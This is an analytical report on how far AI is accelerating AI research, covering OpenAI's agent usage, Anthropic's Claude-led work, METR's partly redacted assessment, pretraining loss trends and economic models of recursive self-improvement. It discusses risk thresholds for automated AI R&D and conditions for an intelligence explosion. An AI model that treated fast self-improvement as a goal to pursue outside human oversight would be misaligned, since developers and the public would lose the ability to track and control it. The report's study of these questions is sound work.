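Many economists expect the tasks that AI can't do to hold back progress for a long time. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole economy with a CES function that combines many tasks, with an elasticity well below 1, which makes every task a *weak link*. If machines could do an infinite amount of every task except one, total output would still be no larger than the output of that last task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation in statistics. Computers do it almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

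In this view, most of the benefit comes late. Under Amdahl's law, making half of the work instantaneous increases output at most 2 times, compared with 10 times for 90% of the work and 100 times for 99%. At an elasticity of 0.5, these limits rise to 4, 100 and 10,000 times, if people can move all their time to the remaining tasks. In both cases, going from 90% to 99% raises the limit far more than automating the first 50%.

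History gives some support to the idea. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but had taken over no new ones. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which improved rapidly. The exact percentage is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

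Their forecasts include a loop much like the one in AI research. Automation helps people find new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary. Less than three weeks earlier, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cited figures from it that put a detectable explosion some time after 2100, though those figures may describe a different scenario.

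In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the weak links but expects them to disappear sooner. Jones's fastest scenario had growth rising to 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. AI research may also have fewer weak links that are hard to automate than the whole economy, because most of a researcher's tasks take place on a computer, while a large part of the economy involves physical work or personal service.

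People most often expect research to keep needing humans for *research taste*, the ability to choose promising problems and recognise dead ends. Anthropic argues that AI could be bad at this for a while and then become good, as it has with other skills. It also thinks taste matters less than people assume, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

Its most direct evidence comes from 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude went in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model that could see how the session turned out then judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did better 64% of the time.

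Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the model had better judgement overall. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between the two models is more informative than either score, but choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for a year.

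Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on an open problem: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The researchers measured progress by how much it narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all of their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

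Even if people still chose the research directions, the gain could be large under Amdahl's law. If those choices made up 5% of the original work and AI did the rest instantly, each researcher could get through 20 times as much work. With the same supply of chips, Greenblatt's formula would give an R&D speed-up of about 5.

If AI also chose research directions, people would no longer limit the pace of progress, but computing power still could. Anthropic expects that pace would then depend on how much computing power is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. AI research can itself ease the limit on computing power, because more efficient methods let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Montoro reports that Anthropic, in its filing, already credits some efficiency gains to Claude's part in developing new models.

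## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The estimates from code output depend on guesses about how much the extra code is worth. AI companies have also measured inputs, such as researchers' hours, agents' running time and computing power; activity, such as the experiments people run and the tasks agents complete; and results, meaning better models. A company could double its use of agents and run twice as many experiments without improving its models any faster, if it learned little from the extra experiments. Only results show directly whether research has sped up, and they don't show whether AI was the cause.

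### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published detailed figures on how much AI its research organisation uses. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that people in the organisation worked more hours than agents ran until June. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth. A follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 for October. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

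The effect on research depends on how much an agent's hour of work is worth compared with a person's. If the two were worth the same, the 3.1 agent days would raise the supply of labour to 4.1 times what people provide alone, and R&D would go about 2.2 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. If an agent's hour were worth a tenth of a person's, R&D would go only about 1.16 times as fast.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Researchers also relied less on colleagues for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. But OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents may not be the main reason for the extra experiments.

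OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need (estimated) | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

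A rough calculation shows how much time such an improvement could save. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 tasks that would each take her three hours, spends half an hour per task describing it and checking the result, and does the failed ones herself. If the agent succeeds on 23% of the tasks, the work takes her 281 hours instead of 300, which is a small gain. If it succeeds on 46%, the work takes 212 hours, and she is about 1.4 times as fast. She would save more time if she could tell in advance which tasks the agent would fail, or correct a failing attempt with a hint.

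In the September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rates could understate how much agents have improved if researchers give them harder work as they improve, or overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

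High-level planning makes up a small share of agents' output so far, which suggests they do little of it. That share could understate their planning, because a decision about what to study may take one sentence while a program may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but expects the overall pace to rise by less than these measures do. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do will take up more of researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit. It seems to have been a limit already in August, when OpenAI restricted work on its most capable class of models for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) on those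 models fell by 59%. Researchers working on other models used about 85% of what this freed, apparently because they had plenty of experiments waiting for chips.

### Research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work.

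The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude did much of the work of judging how much Claude had led. Using models makes it practical to rate a large amount of work, but the raters could share blind spots with the models they are rating. The result also depends on how "led" is defined. In some projects, a researcher had the idea, Claude planned and ran the experiments, and the researcher then chose which result to believe. A different reasonable definition could give a very different percentage. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the percentage itself, provided the raters applied the same standard in both months.

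Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much faster research is going. Total work would be about 1.35 times as large as before (1/0.74) if people led as much as they used to and Claude's 26% was additional, but it might not have grown at all if Claude's projects replaced ones that people would otherwise have led. AI also helps with the other 74%, and the share doesn't count that help.

### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

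The best evidence on results comes from outside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, and how much of any acceleration is due to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR accepts donations but no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

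METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

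One estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could plausibly have been closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch's method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's expected score is:

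1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%. Going from 95% to 98% also takes about one unit, so near the top of a benchmark, a few faulty questions can hide a large improvement or create a false one. METR warns that Anthropic's models are increasingly close to the top of the benchmarks it uses.

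The trend depends a good deal on how one analyses it:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Varying the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another gives the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. For example, if the last few unsolved questions are much harder than the rest, a model that solves some of them has improved more than its score suggests.

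METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then and be a reason to prefer 1.4. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Including those models would then distort the comparison, which would be a reason to prefer 1.9.

Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The released models leave open whether Anthropic's progress has become faster or whether it made one big jump when it introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its earlier Opus. A jump alone would be no reason to expect faster progress afterwards. METR found that the unreleased models make a lasting speedup look more likely.

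There may also have been both a jump and faster progress afterward. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits well. There are too few models to tell whether this is right or whether progress has been a steady 1.9 times the earlier rate with no jump. The difference matters for predicting future progress because the jump may not repeat.

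All of these figures cover tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be graded. Progress on such tasks could have doubled while progress in judging which experiments are worth running rose by much less.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger speedup in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, because programmers in its 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. But the estimates of 12 and 2 could both be roughly right, since faster work on single tasks doesn't raise research output in proportion. One researcher told METR that people now try far more ideas, including experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up.

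### Computing power, hiring and new training methods

METR also had to consider what else could have made progress faster. The most obvious candidate is computing power, which AI companies have been adding very quickly. It could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up, because it was already growing quickly before October 2025 and the earlier trend reflects that growth.

Training compute would have to grow much faster to produce the acceleration by itself. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year, and its index score rises in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. To double the pace through compute alone, the company would have to increase compute ninefold every year. METR examined Anthropic's records of training compute and is confident that faster compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration.

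Likewise, steady hiring is already part of the earlier trend, but a burst of hiring could cause a speed-up. METR, which had the headcount data, judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The public evidence therefore rules out hiring much less firmly than it rules out computing power, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

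METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. This is a subjective estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. It also doesn't mean that AI made research twice as fast. If progress is going at twice its earlier pace, the acceleration is the additional 1.0, and AI's share is 0.8 of that. Without AI's added help, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. The table does the same calculation for other estimates of the pace:

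| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI's added help | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The middle of this range is close to the R&D speed-up of 1.77 that follows from Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift. The agreement is encouraging, but the two numbers have different baselines. Kwa's is relative to research without AI, while METR's is relative to Anthropic's recent past, when its researchers already used AI to some extent. If AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast in that earlier period, a further factor of 1.7 would bring the total speed-up to almost 1.9.

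Another explanation for the acceleration doesn't involve AI helping researchers. In a reply to METR's assessment, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the scores of OpenAI's models on Epoch's index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credits that change to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but show one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same training method a year later.

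This seems to me a serious alternative explanation for the start of the acceleration, and it is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view of October 2026. If the pace doubled once and then stayed the same, as nostalgebraist thinks, AI's contribution would have had to grow about as fast as the other causes faded, which would be something of a coincidence. The pace may instead have kept rising during the year, which would be easy to miss with so few data points. A further rise at Anthropic in 2027, without another new training method or a burst of hiring, would be good evidence for METR's interpretation.

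So far, the acceleration METR attributes to Claude comes mostly from people working with it. Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of what might slow that improvement. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

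METR says much of the evidence the public can't see has several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Seeing it probably wouldn't give the public a simple proof they would accept. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement.

There are some reasons to trust it. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and was free to disclose where redactions mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it's unlikely that they just found what they were looking for. But METR depends on companies for access, and it notes that it could lose access later if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned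 check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached any conclusion.

In May 2026, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions. It also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

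In its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But in the private version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the speedup exceeded a factor of 2, although it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

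A difference of 0.03 matters only because Anthropic attached a warning threshold to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The available measurements are far too imprecise to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so whether a company reports being above or below such a threshold will depend largely on how it treats the uncertainty.

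### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

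This figure is easier to compare with METR's result than most in this area, because both measure a company's recent progress on a capability index against its own past progress. The two companies use different indexes and periods, but I'd guess the difference between the results is at least partly real. Companies adopt AI tools at different speeds, and nostalgebraist's comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic shows that one company's pace can change a year before another's.

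Google DeepMind also found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so about 12% didn't. This doesn't show that its agents are worse than OpenAI's, which completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, while Google DeepMind's figure is a share of code changes.

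A month later, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. This gives a different impression from the October report, perhaps because the situation had changed or because his wording was looser than the report's.

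AI can also contribute a lot to progress that isn't speeding up. Suppose improvements have become harder to find, and without AI the lab would now be progressing at 0.8 times its earlier rate. If AI makes research 1.25 times as fast, the lab will progress at its earlier rate and its index will show a straight line. A steady trend therefore rules out a large net acceleration, but not a large contribution from AI. Similarly, AI might be adding more at Anthropic than METR's figures suggest if progress there would otherwise have slowed.

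### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

The most striking number of all comes from OpenAI's *pretraining loss*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to p_N, its loss is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

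OpenAI published the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. A lower loss means better predictions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

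Because the formula uses natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 2% higher on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17% higher. The sevenfold difference doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because nobody knows how to convert such improvements into amounts of research. A modest change in the work could produce a large change in the loss, or the other way round.

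The change also doesn't have to come from AI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the obvious explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. If OpenAI solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas at once and used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before, loss would fall steeply for a while, even if people had done all of the research. On this account, the slow decline before 2026 was unusual. The fall should level off once OpenAI has caught up, whereas an acceleration driven by AI could continue.

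Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make much better models without its loss trend changing.

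OpenAI seems to have had the opposite experience. Its models' pretraining loss broke sharply from the earlier trend, but their scores on two indexes of finished models' capabilities did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a December note in which METR's researchers hypothesise that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. A new model might predict text much better than an old one but gain less from reasoning at length, so its final scores would rise only as fast as before. If they are right, the improvement in pretraining is real, but much of it hasn't yet raised performance on the tasks that the indexes measure.

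## When faster research makes research faster still

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, that pace could fall back, stay at its new level or keep rising. Any of these could happen even as AI keeps improving and gives researchers more help. The outcome depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

### The condition for lasting acceleration

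Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company can get from a given amount of computing power. In a standard economic model of innovation, A rises at the rate:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × E^λ

Here E is effective research labour and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery, and is below 1 if additional researchers often duplicate each other's work. φ measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, as it seems to be in most industries, each doubling of A takes more work than the one before.

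Suppose the number of researchers stays at L, and AI multiplies each one's output by A^k. If k is 0.5, software has to become four times as efficient to double a researcher's output. Replacing E with L × A^k and dividing by A gives the growth rate of A:

growth rate = c × L^λ × A^(φ + λk − 1)

This rises with A only if the exponent is positive, which means that λk must be greater than 1 − φ. Dividing both sides by 1 − φ gives the condition for acceleration:

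k × r > 1, where r = λ / (1 − φ)

The *returns to research effort*, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so k is 1. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1.

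The table compares two cases in which r is 1.2 (φ is 0 and λ is 1.2) and the first doubling of A takes six months. The numbers of people and chips stay the same.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| k × r | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 18 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 73 months |
| Researcher uplift after ten doublings | 1,024× | 32× |

When k is 0.5, each researcher eventually gets 32 times as much done as at the start, but the tenth doubling still takes about six years because the work gets harder faster than AI makes people more productive. Without any uplift from AI, it would take 256 years.

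Real companies also keep hiring people and buying chips, which has sustained progress so far. Suppose this growth normally doubles A every six months, and a new AI then doubles every researcher's output but never improves again. Progress speeds up at first, then returns to its old pace as the remaining improvements get harder to find. If r is 1.2, the company ends up 1.2 doublings of A, or about seven months, ahead of where it would have been.

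If AI's help keeps growing but k × r stays below 1, the pace instead settles at a higher level:

long-run pace = old pace / (1 − k × r)

The pace doubles if k × r is 0.5 and increases tenfold if it is 0.9. So a doubled pace, like the one METR measured, could be the full effect of a feedback loop that is only halfway to sustaining itself.

### When people remain a bottleneck

The value of k won't stay constant if some of the work always needs a person. Suppose AI can do 90% of a researcher's original work, at a speed proportional to A, and she has to do the other 10% herself. By Amdahl's law, her uplift can't exceed 10. Here, k equals the share of the total time that AI's part of the work takes, and that share shrinks as AI gets faster. The table assumes r is 1.5.

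| AI's speed on its part | Researcher uplift | k | k × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 4.5× | 3.3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10× | 5.3 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 100× | 9.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Progress stops accelerating by itself once the uplift reaches just 3.3. If people had to do only 1% of the work, it would keep accelerating until the uplift reached 33. So teams of people and AI can start this acceleration, but it won't last long unless AI keeps taking over more of the essential work that people do.

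Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a loop in which faster research speeds up further research. In the model, the share of research that only people can do shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. Progress accelerates only if AI gets more efficient at the tasks it already does and the human-only share shrinks, both quickly enough. If efficiency grows too slowly, a company has to spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. If the human-only share shrinks too slowly, the work that people must do delays everything else.

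To estimate how fast that share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, so three doublings would leave about 6% of the original amount.

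Each condition requires a number to exceed 1. The estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the shrinking human share (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

The estimate for the human share may be too high. METR's tasks have clear goals and known completion times, but choosing a research programme has neither. If AI still can't automate some human work as it completes longer tasks, the share could stop shrinking well before it reaches zero.

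AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its own software than others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect this to cause "growth spurts" that later fade. For example, if two necessary processes each use half of a system's computing power, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole system.

### Estimates of the returns to research

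Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Several estimates come from Epoch AI and Forethought. Tadepalli collects them alongside the new efficiency estimate:

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Forethought (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
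| Ho and Parker Whitfill, Epoch AI (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Daniel Eth and Davidson, Forethought (2025) | AI software | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, fully automated AI research could produce much better AI within months, even with fixed computing power. Most of the central estimates in the table support their conclusion, but most of the ranges include values below 1.

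Even the growth of software efficiency is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when the estimate includes all stages of development. Research effort has roughly tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives an r between 0.4 and 2.1. They use an estimate of threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1.

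In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a group that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic gives reasons why these estimates could be wrong in either direction:

- Computing power grew quickly during the period that the estimates cover. Some of the progress they credit to research may have needed that growth, which would make r lower when the supply of chips is fixed.
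- Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools, which would make r higher.
- Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field. This could bias r either way if people in neighbouring fields also contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate.

Small differences in r also matter a lot when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI and got an r of about 1.39. If AI does all the research, as they assumed, each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months.

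With Tadepalli's r of 1.07 and the other assumptions unchanged, a tenfold acceleration would take about seven years and 47 doublings of efficiency. By then, software would be more than 100 trillion times as efficient as at the start, so it would probably reach physical limits long before that. An r just above 1 would satisfy the condition but might never produce anything people would call an explosion.

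### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

The estimates of r provide little information about k, which depends on how much research output rises as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues divide this effect into two steps. More efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI increases research output. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under their assumptions, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raises research output by at least 15%.

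Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have to become 15% more productive when its researchers switched from Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made programmers faster at all. Anthropic's researchers have since reported getting four times as much done with AI. Even if that is accurate, the gain works out at 9% per point, or a k × r of about 0.56. Research also depends on chips, so k × r was probably lower still. In the earlier formula, a value of 0.56 would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast, but progress would not accelerate indefinitely.

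That average could hide a rapid rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each improvement in AI now helps research more than earlier ones did, and they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Self-reported uplift at Anthropic also rose from about 4 in the spring to about 12 in October. Taken literally, that increase would exceed 15% per point if the company's best model gained fewer than seven or eight points over that period. These self-reports can't settle whether each improvement now helps more, but Anthropic could get much better evidence from a trial like METR's comparison of two models.

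### Whether computing power blocks the loop

A company can copy AI researchers much more quickly than it can build data centres. If millions of AI researchers have to share the chips that thousands of people used before, most may be left waiting for experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition changes with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. The table applies when AI can fully replace human researchers, the supply of chips is fixed and φ is below 1. The middle row uses the labour weight of 0.55 from Greenblatt's formula.

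| Elasticity | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1.8 |
| Below 1 | Impossible |

If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research output. Once AI researchers get close to that cap, k falls towards zero, as it does when people are the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing power would be good substitutes.

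But experiments also got bigger. If researchers need a certain number of experiments on models near the size of the best ones, each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. Allowing for this gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity near zero, extra labour would be almost useless without extra chips.

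The data are too weak to choose between these results. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used nine times as much as final training runs. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but there is little evidence that it did.

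More efficient software may not solve the problem, because it also makes the best models more advanced. Researchers can do more with each experiment, but a realistic test may still need as many chips as before. AI could relieve the bottleneck by learning to predict from small experiments what will work in large ones, though this is harder for ideas that help only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantages appear mainly in big models. An automated researcher limited to small experiments might have rejected it.

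According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. This favors the view of people who expect rapid acceleration, but Anthropic's chip supply was growing throughout. A company that avoids a bottleneck while adding chips could still hit one if AI increases the demand for experiments much faster than the chip supply grows.

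Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more, whereas the tenth doubling in the accelerating example took 1.7 months. Companies might get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model or finding faster ways to train. Data could also be a limit, though less so in programming and mathematics, where AI can generate its own practice problems and check the answers.

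Better AI can also speed up research by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips. This feedback loop is slower because manufacturing chips and building data centres takes time, but it could sustain progress when software improvements alone would not.

### Forecasts of rapid acceleration

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if METR's estimate is right. METR measured progress in capabilities, which comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. Software has to improve two to three times as fast as before for AI's help with software to double the overall pace.

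In a Cobb-Douglas model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up progress two to three times requires researchers' output to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, so uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses it is now about 10, but thinks a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

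This is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.8. The earlier match between Kwa's and METR's figures may therefore be a coincidence, because Kwa's covers the pace of research and METR's covers progress in capabilities.

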